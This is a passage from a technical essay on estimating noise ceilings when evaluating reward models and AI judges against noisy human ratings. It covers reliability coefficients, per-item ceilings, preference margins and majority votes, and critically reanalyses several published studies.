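Whether 0.961 is a good result depends on whose opinion the company wants. The five people's tastes belong in the target if they are an editorial board whose approval is the goal, but not if they stand in for millions of users, because then their tastes only reflect who happened to be recruited. If five new people rated the same items, the model that had learned the old panel's tastes perfectly would correlate only 0.80 with the new means, compared with 0.877 for a model that had learned the signal alone.

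A model that is told who gave each rating, and has seen enough of that person's earlier ratings, could learn the rater's severity as well as their taste. Its ceiling for a single rating would then be √(2.5/3.0) = 0.913 instead of 0.577. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022) built a system of this kind for toxic comments. It models every rater in the dataset, lets a practitioner choose the make-up of a jury, and predicts how the jurors would vote. Practitioners' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

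### Which extra ratings to collect

Each kind of dependence requires a different comparison. Raters on one panel may agree because they are correct or because they share a bias, so their agreement isn't enough to tell which. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels from people and AI judges, keeps both explanations open as new judgements come in. A company can often find out which is right by buying some additional ratings.

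| Extra ratings | Error they help to measure | Result in the examples above |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh panel from the same population, working separately | Error shared by one panel | Covariance of two ratings falls from 1.4 to 1.0 |
| New raters for the test data | Tastes the model has learned | Correlation falls from 0.961 to 0.80 |
| The same people rating the same responses again | Momentary noise, as opposed to taste | Half the mean squared difference is 0.5 |
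| Experts or another measure of quality | Error shared by the population | Normalised agreement is 0.775 |

A fresh panel also gives the correct ceiling directly. In the example with correlated errors, the means of two separate panels of five would correlate at 0.58, so the ceiling is the square root of that, 0.76. Splitting one panel into halves wouldn't work, because the halves share the same error. The second panel must also work without the first panel's tools, because if both see suggestions from the same AI, they will repeat its mistakes.

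Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues developed in the 1960s, provides a framework for these comparisons. Ten Hove and colleagues base their guidelines on it. The theory treats a rating as one sample from all the ratings that other raters might have given on other occasions. Researchers first run a generalizability study to estimate how much variance comes from items, raters, occasions and their combinations. They then use these estimates in a decision study to calculate the reliability of designs they haven't tried.

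To separate taste from momentary noise, raters have to judge the same items more than once. Ten Hove and colleagues note that an ICC for fixed raters requires the same separation, unless researchers simply assume that raters have no particular tastes. If each response has its own k raters and each of them rates it m times, the noise variance of the mean is

$$\frac{\text{severity}+\text{taste}}{k}+\frac{\text{momentary noise}}{km}$$

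For helpfulness, asking the same five raters again lowers the noise variance only from 0.40 to 0.35 and raises the ceiling from 0.845 to 0.861. Spending the same money on five new raters would lower the noise variance to 0.20 and raise the ceiling to 0.913. Repeats are therefore a poor way to improve the ratings, and having raters repeat a small subset of responses is enough to measure their consistency. The second round should come late enough that raters have forgotten their first answers, or they will seem more consistent than they are.

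### How consistent are real raters?

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, used repeats to separate stable opinions from slips. Their method estimates a rater's primary label, the one that person would choose most often if asked the same question many times. If a rater departs from it with probability p, two answers to a yes-or-no question differ with probability d = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

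$$p=\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}$$

The study's largest dataset came from Jigsaw, a Google unit, and contained 1.8 million online comments and about 100,000 repeated judgements of toxicity. On comments that 55% to 60% of raters called toxic, people who judged the same comment twice contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which implies that about 18% of labels were not the rater's primary label.

We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the disagreement is lasting. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, 24 of the 45 possible pairs of raters (53%) disagree. Dividing 29% by 53% suggests that a little over half of the variance among raters of such a comment is momentary. In the helpfulness data, momentary noise makes up only a quarter of the 2.0. This share varies across real tasks. When people rated web pages for adult content, only about 5% of labels were slips, and nearly all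 the disagreement was lasting.

Gordon and colleagues then tested a toxicity classifier on ROC AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. It scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against individual raters' estimated primary labels. A classifier that always gave the majority's verdict would score 0.734. A classifier with graded outputs could do better by also ranking comments by the size of the majority, although Gordon and colleagues call 0.734 the highest possible score. Their correction seems to work in the right direction. On comments that the same person had judged at least three times, it moved the estimated accuracy 27% closer to the value based on people's most frequent answers.

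The method assumes that raters' errors are random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some are not (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot responses, they found that one person had given scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which the user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot offered to help. They examined 44 cases in which someone had scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 were ratings with no real preference behind them, and 14 were opinions that people had formed on the spot and could have formed differently. Because the researchers selected these cases for inconsistency, we can't use them to estimate how common inconsistency is.

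A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how consistent raters are. In it, 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. People's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for instructions to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Part of this inconsistency may be a reaction to the wording, and if most raters reacted the same way, the reaction would count as signal in the ICC.

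The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the highly inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Collecting more ratings from the same mix of people would not cancel this tendency, because it shifts the average rating itself. Some of the difference may have a simpler explanation, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. High ratings and consistency could therefore go together even if carelessness did not push ratings up or down. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce better reward models.

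Ghafouri and colleagues also warn that repeated ratings can't reveal a misunderstanding that a rater applies every time. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another emotionally supportive, and each may repeat their own scores a month later. The ICC counts a misreading as taste if only some raters share it, and as signal if they all do. To detect such misreadings, they suggest comparing how different groups respond to related questions, or interviewing raters about what they thought they were rating.

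## When people agree on some items and not on others

Most people would agree on whether a chatbot gave the right boiling point of water, but not on whether its joke was funny. So far, every response in the helpfulness data has had a noise variance of 2.0. Suppose instead that half the responses are easy to judge, with a single-rating noise variance of 0.5, and the other half are contested, with a noise variance of 3.5. The average noise variance is still 2.0. Both halves have the same average signal and a signal variance of 1.0, and every response has five ratings.

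| Responses | Noise variance of the mean | Reliability | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.953 |
| Contested half | 0.70 | 0.588 | 0.767 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.714 | 0.845 |

Unequal noise across items doesn't change the ceiling for the whole set, because the formula uses only the average noise variance. ICC(1,k) estimates that average correctly through W, the mean square within items, which averages the variance of each item's ratings over all items. But unequal noise makes W less precise, so a confidence interval that assumes equal noise can be too narrow. Bootstrapping the items avoids this.

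Some difference in agreement between items is unavoidable on a scale with fixed ends. Pieper and Voran (2026), in *Bounds on Agreement between Subjective and Objective Measurements*, note that a recording can average exactly 1 out of 5 only if everyone gives it a 1, so the noise must be zero at both ends of the scale. They model a vote as a draw from a binomial distribution, which gives a noise variance of (Y − 1)(5 − Y)/4 for a recording of true quality Y, or 1.0 in the middle of the scale and 0.44 at a quality of 4.5. In 17 of the 18 listening and viewing tests they examined, real votes varied somewhat less than the model predicts, perhaps because people save the extreme marks for extreme recordings. The model is still useful for datasets that publish only mean ratings, since the ceiling it implied was within about 0.02 of the ceiling from the actual votes in all 18 tests.

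### Unequal numbers of ratings

Unequal noise is a problem when items also have different numbers of ratings. A company might request extra ratings for contested responses, or it might get more ratings of the easy ones because people skip the hard ones. The average stays at five ratings per response throughout the table. The last column divides the average noise variance of 2.0 by the average number of ratings, as Pieper and Voran do.

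| Ratings per easy response | Ratings per contested response | Noise variance of the mean | Correct ceiling | Ceiling from the two averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.845 | 0.845 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.33 | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.62 | 0.786 | 0.868 |

The shortcut gets the direction of the change wrong in both unequal designs. The one-way ICC is even less accurate, giving ceilings of about 0.78 and 0.91, because W gives more weight to items with more ratings. The harmonic mean of the numbers of ratings worked for the street-safety data but doesn't help here, because it is correct only if the number of ratings is unrelated to how much people disagree.

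### Rho-Perfect

Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, solves this by estimating the noise in each item's mean separately and averaging afterwards. He defines rho-Perfect as the correlation between a perfect predictor, which outputs the expected rating of every item, and the observed mean ratings. This is the noise ceiling under another name. If item i has mᵢ ratings with mean ȳᵢ and sample variance sᵢ², and there are n items, the estimate is

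$$\rho\text{-Perfect}=\sqrt{\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{s_i^2}{m_i}}{\operatorname{Var}(\bar y)}}$$

The five ratings of response A in the helpfulness data have a sample variance of 1.67, so the estimated noise variance of A's mean is 1.67/5 = 0.33. For response B the figures are 3.09 and 0.62. Subtracting the average noise variance across all responses from the variance of the means gives an estimate of the signal variance. Five ratings give only a rough estimate of the noise in any one response, but the errors largely cancel over many responses. Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with at least three ratings each.

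When every item has k ratings, the square of rho-Perfect is exactly ICC(1,k). The mean square between items, B, is then k times the variance of the means, and W is the average of the sample variances, so

$$\rho\text{-Perfect}^2=1-\frac{W/k}{B/k}=\frac{B-W}{B}$$

Like the one-way form, rho-Perfect therefore gives too low a ceiling when the same people rate every item. It also assumes that raters' errors on an item are uncorrelated.

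### Testing the estimate

If two similar panels rate the same items independently, the correlation between their mean ratings should equal the square of rho-Perfect. Cumlin knew of no public dataset rated by two such panels, so he split existing datasets in half, computed rho-Perfect from the first half alone, and compared its square with the correlation between the halves. He used BVCC and SOMOS, which contain ratings of speech quality; MovieLens, which contains ratings of films; and MERP, which contains ratings of how emotionally intense people found 60 songs. BVCC has exactly eight ratings per clip, while MovieLens has from 5 to 583 per film, with an average of 74.

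The table gives the results when all of each rater's scores went into the same half. The last column is the square root of the Spearman–Brown-corrected correlation between the halves.

| Dataset | Correlation between halves | Rho-Perfect squared | ICC(2,k) | Ceiling for the full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC | 0.801 | 0.796 | 0.822 | 0.94 |
| MovieLens | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.898 | 0.92 |
| SOMOS | 0.297 | 0.269 | 0.326 | 0.68 |
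| MERP | 0.502 | 0.483 | 0.554 | 0.82 |

Rho-Perfect is close on every dataset, though always slightly low. ICC(2,k) is also close except on MovieLens, where it makes the film ratings look more reliable than BVCC's speech ratings even though the two halves of the film ratings agree less. Cumlin attributes this to the very uneven number of ratings per film. Each half of MovieLens averages about 37 ratings per film, but most of the noise comes from obscure films with only a few. If noise were equal across films, an effective number of about 11 ratings per film instead of 37 would account for the whole discrepancy.

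Cumlin also tried a measure that speech researchers had used before, which correlates the mean ratings from a random half of the raters with the mean ratings from all of them. It gave 0.716 for SOMOS, where separate halves correlate at only 0.297. Because the half's ratings are also included in the full set, even pure noise would give a correlation of about √0.5, or 0.71.

One check in the paper is less convincing. As evidence that raters' errors are independent, Cumlin reports that the covariance between the two halves, given the item, was below 10⁻¹⁸ in every dataset. Real data can't produce a number that small. With two independent panels of five and a thousand helpfulness responses, chance alone would typically produce a covariance of about 0.01 in either direction. A value of zero to machine precision most likely comes from the algebra. For instance, subtracting each item's own mean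 makes the deviations sum to zero whatever the raters did.

A better calculation wouldn't show whether raters' errors are independent either, because an error common to the whole population counts as signal, and an error shared by one panel appears in both halves when the panel is split. The close match in the table shows that the formula handles unequal noise and unequal numbers of ratings, but testing independence requires separate panels.

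### Ceilings for subsets

When a model does badly on one kind of item, the ceiling for the whole dataset can't show whether that is because of the model or the ratings. In the example with easy and contested responses, a perfect model would correlate 0.767 with the mean ratings of the contested half. It would appear to fall 9% short of the overall ceiling of 0.845 on that half and to exceed it by 13% on the easy half.

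Cumlin calculated separate ceilings for DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts speech quality, using 2,500 recordings from the NISQA dataset, each with five ratings.

| Recordings | Model's correlation | Rho-Perfect | Share of own ceiling | Share of overall ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.873 | 0.954 | 92% | 92% |
| Bandpass filtered (highest and lowest pitches removed) | 0.934 | 0.969 | 96% | 98% |
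| Clean | 0.621 | 0.816 | 76% | 65% |
| Distortion in bursts | 0.392 | 0.701 | 56% | 41% |

Cumlin concludes that both a better model and more reliable ratings would help with bursty distortions. If the model had reached 92% of the ceiling on these recordings, as it does overall, it would have scored 0.64. By this estimate, rating noise accounts for the drop from 0.87 to 0.64, and the model for the further drop to 0.39. The model doesn't necessarily make larger errors on these recordings. If they differ less in quality, errors of the usual size lower the correlation more. A narrow range of quality also lowers the ceiling, which probably explains the low ceiling for clean recordings, since most of them should sound good. The paper gives neither the sizes of the subsets nor confidence intervals, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

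These subsets are legitimate because the type of distortion was known before anyone rated the recordings. But selecting items because the raters happened to agree on them biases the estimated ceiling. In the original helpfulness data, every response has a noise variance of 2.0. If that noise follows a bell curve, the estimated ceiling is 0.96 for the quarter of responses whose five ratings are closest together and 0.66 for the quarter whose ratings are furthest apart. The true ceiling is 0.845 for both, because with bell-shaped noise five ratings can lie close together and still all be too high. The gap between the two estimates could easily mislead the company into thinking some responses are much harder to judge than others.

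Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, recommend reporting a model's results separately by how much people agreed. In MNLI, one of their datasets, five people labelled each pair of sentences by whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The researchers compared the majority human label with the majority of 20 labels from Claude 3 Sonnet. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

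| Sentence pairs | Share of data | People with each other | Claude with the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| All five people agree | 58% | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Four of five agree | 25% | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 0.04 | 0.37 |

Claude falls well short of people on the pairs where people are certain, though overall it seems to do as well as they do. Elangovan and colleagues call this overall result an illusion created by the disputed pairs. They also show that a program choosing labels at random can look as good as a person on disputed items, because when two people disagree, a third label can't agree with either of them any less than they agree with each other.

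The human figures of 1.00 and 0.04 mostly reflect how the researchers sorted the data, and a sixth person wouldn't have scored 1.00 on the unanimous pairs. But Claude's errors on those pairs are largely real. Its label differed from the unanimous one on 11% of them, and noise can explain few of those cases. If 70% of people would choose one label for a pair and 30% would choose another, five people who all agree will have chosen the less popular label only 1.4% of the time. To compare Claude with people fairly, one could sort the pairs by four people's labels and then test Claude and the fifth person on the same pairs.

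### When the mean is nobody's opinion

Noise can also be high when raters are sure of their opinions but split into two camps. Suppose such a split accounts for 3.0 of the 3.5 noise variance for contested responses. Half the raters place each response about 1.7 points above its mean and the other half place it about 1.7 points below, and which camp rates higher varies by response. A response with a signal of 5.0 then gets about 6.7 from one camp and 3.3 from the other, though hardly anyone thinks it deserves a 5.

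The ceiling of 0.767 for the contested half is still correct for predicting the means of five random raters, but a model that reached it would correlate only 0.50 with either camp's opinion of those responses. If the company knows which camp each person belongs to, it can build a model for one camp and test it on five raters from that camp, where the ceiling would be 0.99.

Small panels hide this split. If raters are evenly split between the two camps, a panel of five has a 37.5% chance of including at least four from the same camp, which typically moves the mean more than a point away from 5. The response then looks good or bad depending on which raters were chosen. Five ratings are also rarely enough to distinguish two camps from ordinary wide scatter.

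Elangovan and colleagues question whether any single rating can represent an item on subjective tasks, particularly when there are only three ratings per item. They propose comparing whole distributions instead. They sort items into bins by median human rating, then pool the human ratings and the model's ratings separately within each bin. They measure how far apart the two distributions are with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when they are identical. Comparing distributions revealed a fault in one AI judge that rated the coherence of summaries. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.56 with people's, but it never gave a 1 and hardly ever gave a 5, while the median human rating was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

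Pooling can hide errors on individual items, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose four people all give one summary a 3, and another summary gets 1, 1, 5 and 5. Both have a median of 3, so they go into the same bin. A judge that swapped the two distributions, predicting a split on the first summary and consensus on the second, would still get a perfect score. Comparing distributions item by item would catch this error but requires many more ratings of each item.

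### More items or more ratings?

With a fixed budget, every extra rating of one response means one fewer for another. The best balance depends on what the ratings are for. If the company only wants the average helpfulness of a chatbot's responses, it should collect one rating each for as many responses as possible. For n responses with k ratings each, the sampling variance of the average is

$$\frac{S}{n}+\frac{V}{nk}$$

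where S is the variance of the signal and V is the noise variance of one rating. The budget fixes nk and therefore the second term, so more responses can only help. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, found the same in practice. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, then simulated smaller studies and checked how often two of them ranked the systems consistently. Rating n documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. It mattered even more that one person rated every system's translation of a given document. For English–German this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations without restriction, because a strict rater then marks all the systems down together.

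Estimating a noise ceiling, however, takes at least two ratings per response. The next table shows how precisely 1,000 ratings determine a ceiling-normalised score when the model's true correlation with the signal is 0.70. It assumes normal distributions, independent raters and equal noise. The last column uses a single-rating reliability of 0.16, roughly that of the street-safety ratings.

| Ratings per response | Responses | Standard error, helpfulness data | Standard error, noisier ratings |
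|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 333 | 0.048 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.051 | 0.075 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.061 | 0.078 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.079 | 0.091 |

For the helpfulness data, two to five ratings per response work about equally well. Noisier data need five to ten. If the company can tell in advance which responses people will disagree about, it can also divide the ratings unevenly. The average noise in the means is lowest when each item's number of ratings is proportional to the square root of its noise variance. In the example with an easy and a contested half, this means about three ratings for each easy item and seven for each contested one, which raises the ceiling from 0.845 to 0.866 at no extra cost.

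Some researchers recommend far more ratings per item. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated a perfect model and a slightly damaged copy of it to find how much data a significance test would need to tell them apart. When they scored the models by their average distance from the mean human rating, collecting more ratings of fewer items worked better, in some cases as many as 100 per item. With 1,000 items, the test needed at least 25 raters for each. When they only counted the items on which each model came closer to the mean, having more items worked better. Noise in the human mean adds to both models' distances and can hide a small difference between them, but it often doesn't change which model is closer on an item.

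Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the simulations to categorical data and again favoured more ratings per item. When each item had more than ten ratings, a total of 1,000 or fewer was enough to capture the spread of human opinion, which a company would need to find camps. But *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) recommends spreading ratings over more items when the goal is to predict how a whole panel will label the emotion in a conversation. It reports that a second label on the same item improved predictions less than half as much as the first, and that with a fixed budget, labelling more items gave better predictions at all 15 budgets tested, significantly so at 14.

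These simulations treat every rating as if it came from a new person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, kept track of who rated what. In a dataset of toxic comments, each group of raters rated a batch of 20 comments. Accounting for this grouping, it took 2,500 ratings to separate two models by majority-vote accuracy, up from 500 without it. The best number of ratings per item ranged from 1 to 100, depending on the dataset and the measure.

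At the upper end, the budget for one dataset of chatbot conversations covered only ten conversations, with 100 ratings each. This was enough because the researchers had made the worse model by randomly changing ratings across all conversations, so the errors would show up in any ten. A real model may fail only on medical questions or only on long conversations, which a test with ten conversations could easily miss.

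## Ceilings for choices between two answers

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by accuracy instead of correlation. They take pairs of responses that people have compared and count how often the model gives the higher score to the response people preferred. Because people disagree about these pairs, accuracy also has a ceiling, but that ceiling isn't the square root of the reliability.

### Preference margins

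The preference margin of a pair, m, is the share of raters who prefer the more popular response minus the share who prefer the other. If 70% of raters would choose one response and 30% the other, m is 0.4. As with the helpful and unhelpful labels earlier, two random raters then agree 58% of the time, while a model that picks the more popular response matches a new rater 70% of the time. No model that sees only the pair can do better. For any pair,

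$$\text{agreement between two raters}=\frac{1+m^2}{2},\qquad \text{best accuracy}=\frac{1+m}{2}$$

| Raters who prefer the more popular response | Margin | Two raters agree | Best accuracy against one new rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 52% | 60% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 58% | 70% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 82% | 90% |
| 100% | 1 | 100% | 100% |

For a whole dataset, we replace m and m² with their averages over all pairs. The accuracy ceiling then depends on the average margin, E[m], and agreement depends on the average squared margin, E[m²].

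The ICC depends on the squared margin too. Record each choice as +1 if the rater prefers the response on the left and −1 if the rater prefers the one on the right. If the order is random, the choices average zero and have a variance of 1. The signal of a pair is +m or −m, so its variance is E[m²], and the ICC of a single choice is

$$\text{ICC}=E[m^2]=2\times\text{agreement}-1$$

When raters choose the left and right responses equally often, the ICC is twice their agreement rate minus one, so raters who agree on 73% of pairs have an ICC of 0.46. The formula fails if the stronger system's response is always on the left, because raters then choose the left more often. Swapping the two responses in a random half of the pairs fixes this.

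### Why agreement does not determine the ceiling

Two datasets with 73% agreement between raters can have different ceilings. In the first, raters are unanimous on 46% of the pairs and split evenly on the other 54%. A perfect model matches a rater's answer on all of the unanimous pairs and half of the rest, or 73% overall. In the second, raters split 84 to 16 on every pair. Two raters still agree 73% of the time, but a perfect model matches a rater's answer 84% of the time.

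These two datasets are the extremes. A margin lies between 0 and 1, so its square can't be larger than the margin itself, and the average margin can't exceed the square root of the average squared margin. It follows that

$$\text{agreement}\;\le\;\text{accuracy ceiling}\;\le\;\frac{1+\sqrt{2\times\text{agreement}-1}}{2}$$

The square root of the ICC gives the upper end of this range, which is correct only if people find every pair equally hard.

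In *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), Beigman Klebanov and Beigman assume that raters always agree on easy items and toss a coin on hard ones. If both labels are equally common, Cohen's kappa then estimates the share of easy items. A kappa of 0.8, which researchers usually regard as a sign of good data, would mean that a fifth of the items have no settled answer.

One proposal is to test models only on items that all raters labelled the same way, and to estimate how many of those items the raters agreed on by chance. If two people label 1,000 items and agree on 900, up to 125 of the 900 could be chance agreements, at 95% confidence. Five raters can produce a cleaner test set even with a kappa of only about 0.64. If they are unanimous on 660 items, at most 5% of those are chance agreements.

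The helpfulness data fall between the extremes. Suppose the company pairs its responses at random and asks people which response in each pair is more helpful. Each person judges both responses in a pair, so their severity cancels out. The difference between the two signals has a variance of 2.0, and the difference between the two residuals has a variance of 3.0. If both differences follow a bell curve, two raters agree on 63% of pairs and the ceiling is 72%. The agreement rate alone would only place the ceiling between 63% and 76%.

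The reward model that correlates 0.70 with the helpfulness signal would be right on 65% of these pairs. That is 90% of the ceiling, but guessing would be right on 50% of the pairs. The model gains 15 of the 22 percentage points between guessing and the ceiling, or about two thirds.

### Majority votes raise the ceiling

Many benchmarks ask several people about each pair and use the majority's choice as the correct answer. This target is less noisy than one person's choice, so the ceiling is higher. If 70% of raters prefer one response, that response wins a vote of three raters 78% of the time and a vote of five 84% of the time. The table gives the results for the helpfulness pairs.

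| Raters in the vote | Accuracy ceiling | Accuracy of the model that correlates 0.70 with the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 65% |
| 3 | 78% | 68% |
| 5 | 82% | 70% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 75% |

The ceiling approaches 100% as the number of voters grows, even if people are almost evenly divided. With enough voters, a pair of responses that splits the population 55 to 45 has a stable winner, and a model that picks the other response loses as much accuracy as it would if the split were 95 to 5.

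A ceiling is meaningful only for a particular target. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) distinguishes three targets: the label of one random rater, the majority vote, and the full distribution of labels. Published studies often calculate the ceiling for one target and compare it with a model's score on another.

### Designers and coin tosses

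Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *TASTE*, asked professional designers to compare posters, logos and other designs from four image generators. For each of nine criteria, such as typography and colour harmony, five designers compared all the images. The paper gives two ceilings for a model that predicts the designers' choices, 0.741 and 0.767.

Zhu and colleagues describe the first as the accuracy of one designer against the majority of the other four. Their formula, however, takes the share of all five votes that went to the winner. Each designer's vote therefore counts towards the majority it is compared with, and five designers voting at random would still score well.

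| Vote | Share of pairs in TASTE | Share with five coin tosses | Winner's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 17.3% | 6.3% | 1.0 |
| 4–1 | 36.1% | 31.3% | 0.8 |
| 3–2 | 46.6% | 62.5% | 0.6 |
| Average winner's share | 0.741 | 0.688 | |

The paper gives the coin-toss value as 0.625, but that is the chance of a 3–2 vote. If we leave out each designer's own vote and count a tie among the other four as half right, the designers' accuracy falls from 0.741 to 0.60.

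The second ceiling gives a model full marks on 5–0 and 4–1 votes and half marks on 3–2 votes. If every vote were a coin toss, this ceiling would also be 0.688, although no model can predict a coin toss more than half the time. Some 4–1 votes are due to luck, and some 3–2 votes reflect a real preference.

The votes allow a better estimate. Two designers agree on 57.6% of pairs, so the ceiling against one new designer is between 58% and 70%. Each pair has five votes, so the share of unanimous votes gives some information about how much the margins vary, which narrows the range to between 63% and 69%. The ceiling against the majority of five is between 70% and 81%. These ranges assume that the designers vote independently and come from one population.

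The same calculation shows that a sixth designer would match the majority of the five on about 62% of pairs. Zhu and colleagues trained a small model on their data and report an accuracy of 0.611, which they describe as approaching a single-rater ceiling of 0.741. If they scored the model against the majority, it was already about as accurate as a typical designer. None of the nine existing models they tested exceeded 0.543.

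### Travel experts and symmetric noise

Another approach is to assume that every pair has one correct label, which people sometimes get wrong. In *TripScore*, Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) used this assumption to assess an automatic score for travel plans. They recruited 203 travel experts and had three of them judge each of 1,468 pairs of plans. The experts could choose plan A, plan B or neither, and two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.69% of the time.

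In their symmetric-noise model, each expert gives the correct label with probability r, and the errors fall equally on the remaining labels. With K possible labels,

$$\text{agreement}=r^2+\frac{(1-r)^2}{K-1}$$

For three labels this gives r = 0.839, which Qu and colleagues call the human reliability ceiling. The automatic score matched the experts' choices on 60.29% of pairs. After correcting for the experts' errors, Qu and colleagues estimate that the score matches the correct label 68.9% of the time, which is 82.1% of the human ceiling.

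The correction assumes that the system was scored against single experts, but it was scored against majority votes. Under the paper's own noise model, a majority of three experts is right about 96% of the time, so there is little noise to correct for. The adjusted accuracy should be about 61%, which is 73% of a typical expert's accuracy rather than 82%.

The assumption that all pairs are equally hard is also difficult to verify. Qu and colleagues check it by calculating how often all three experts should agree. Their model gives 59.4%, and the observed figure is 59.0%. But if there are only two options, agreement between two raters determines how often three will agree, whatever the mix of easy and hard pairs. The option to choose neither plan makes the check only slightly more informative. Suppose the experts are unanimous on 47% of pairs and on the rest toss a coin between the plans, choosing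 neither 4% of the time. They would all agree on 59.0% of pairs, as observed.

With this mix, the best possible accuracy would be about 73% instead of 84% against a single expert, and about 74% instead of 96% against majority votes for one of the plans. The experts' votes fit both accounts, so we can't use them to determine how much the automatic score could improve.

### Speech that listeners can hardly tell apart

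In *The Limits of Reference-Free Speech Quality Metrics as Evaluators and Rewards*, Asonitis, Zuluaga Gomez and colleagues (2026) tested whether automatic quality metrics pick the speech clip that listeners prefer. They defined the human ceiling as the share of listeners who agree with the majority on pairs with a clear majority. This ceiling is 0.887 for BVCC, 0.836 for SOMOS and 0.764 for TTS-HP, a set of clips from four commercial systems with 15 votes per pair. They scored the metrics on all pairs with a winner, including those with a narrow majority.

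The two sets of pairs aren't comparable, because choosing pairs with a clear majority raises the ceiling even if listeners are guessing. If 15 listeners guess at random, the majority answer gets 60% of the votes on average. If we keep only the pairs on which at least 11 of the 15 agree, the average rises to 76%, about the same as the published ceiling for TTS-HP.

On BVCC, three metrics scored above the supposed limit, with SCOREQ the highest at 0.909. A metric can do this without hearing better than people do, because the listeners' own choices are noisy. Asonitis and colleagues also split each panel in half and found that the majority choices of the two halves agreed on 81% of BVCC pairs. A perfect model could therefore match a half-panel's majority on up to 89% of pairs, and the full panel's on more.

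For TTS-HP, the two halves agreed only 53% of the time, so the ceiling for agreement with the majority of all 15 listeners is between 53% and roughly 67%. The best single metric scored 52.8%. It may be close to the ceiling or some way below it, but the gap is much smaller than one would infer from the published figure of 0.764. Asonitis and colleagues attribute the metrics' poor results on clean speech to listeners' near-random agreement. The metrics could still detect added noise in otherwise clean clips.

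### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

Averaging the winning response's share of the votes over all pairs overestimates the ceiling, because chance tends to inflate the winner's share. If two of three raters prefer a response, this method estimates that 67% of the whole population would choose it. If raters chose by tossing a coin, the true ceiling would be 50%, but the method would give 75% with three votes per pair, 69% with five, 60% with 15 and 54% with 100.

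Agreement doesn't have this problem, because two votes per pair are enough to estimate E[m²] without bias, given enough pairs. But no fixed number of votes per pair allows an unbiased estimate of E[m]. With two or three votes per pair, E[m²] is all that can be learned about the margins, even from infinitely many pairs. Adding pairs therefore makes the estimate of the ceiling's range more precise but doesn't narrow the range itself.

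Inoshita asked how much of a classifier's error was irreducible, meaning that no model could have avoided it, on GoEmotions, a dataset of short texts with about 3.4 raters per text. This irreducible error is called the Bayes error, the error rate of a model that always picks the most popular label for each text. To keep the estimate separate from the test, Inoshita calculated the Bayes error from some of the raters and scored the classifier against the others.

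The classifier disagreed with a random rater 38.8% of the time when the emotions were grouped into seven classes. The irreducible share of that error depended heavily on the method used to estimate it.

| How the Bayes error was estimated | Irreducible share of the error |
|---|---|
| Observed label shares, with estimated slips removed | 0.38 |
| Observed label shares | about 0.52 |
| Methods that correct for the small number of raters | 0.90 to 1.03 |

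The first estimate suggests that a better classifier could avoid more than half of the errors, and the last suggests that the classifier cannot be improved. A share above 1 is impossible, since it would mean that the classifier makes fewer errors than the best possible model. Inoshita treats such values as a warning that the estimate or the test is wrong, not as evidence of superhuman performance.

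Correcting for the small number of raters requires assumptions about labels that no rater chose. One of Inoshita's methods, empirical Bayes, estimates each text's label distribution from patterns across the whole dataset. Removing slips from the observed shares has the opposite effect to this correction, because it counts less of the disagreement as irreducible. This makes the first estimate very cautious, since a model tested on raw labels can't predict slips either.

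Inoshita accepts a claim only if it holds under the most cautious estimator and several changes in the settings. One claim that met this standard is that at least about 33% of the classifier's error on GoEmotions is irreducible. The choice of estimator also mattered for two-way labels. When the question was whether a text expressed one particular emotion, the estimated average Bayes error was 2.7% when calculated directly from the observed shares, 3.7% with a correction, and 11.2% using the upper estimate.

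A small set of pairs with many votes each would be more useful to the company than a large set with three votes each. If it uses the large set, it should publish the agreement between raters and the whole range of ceilings consistent with that agreement.

### Agreement in preference datasets

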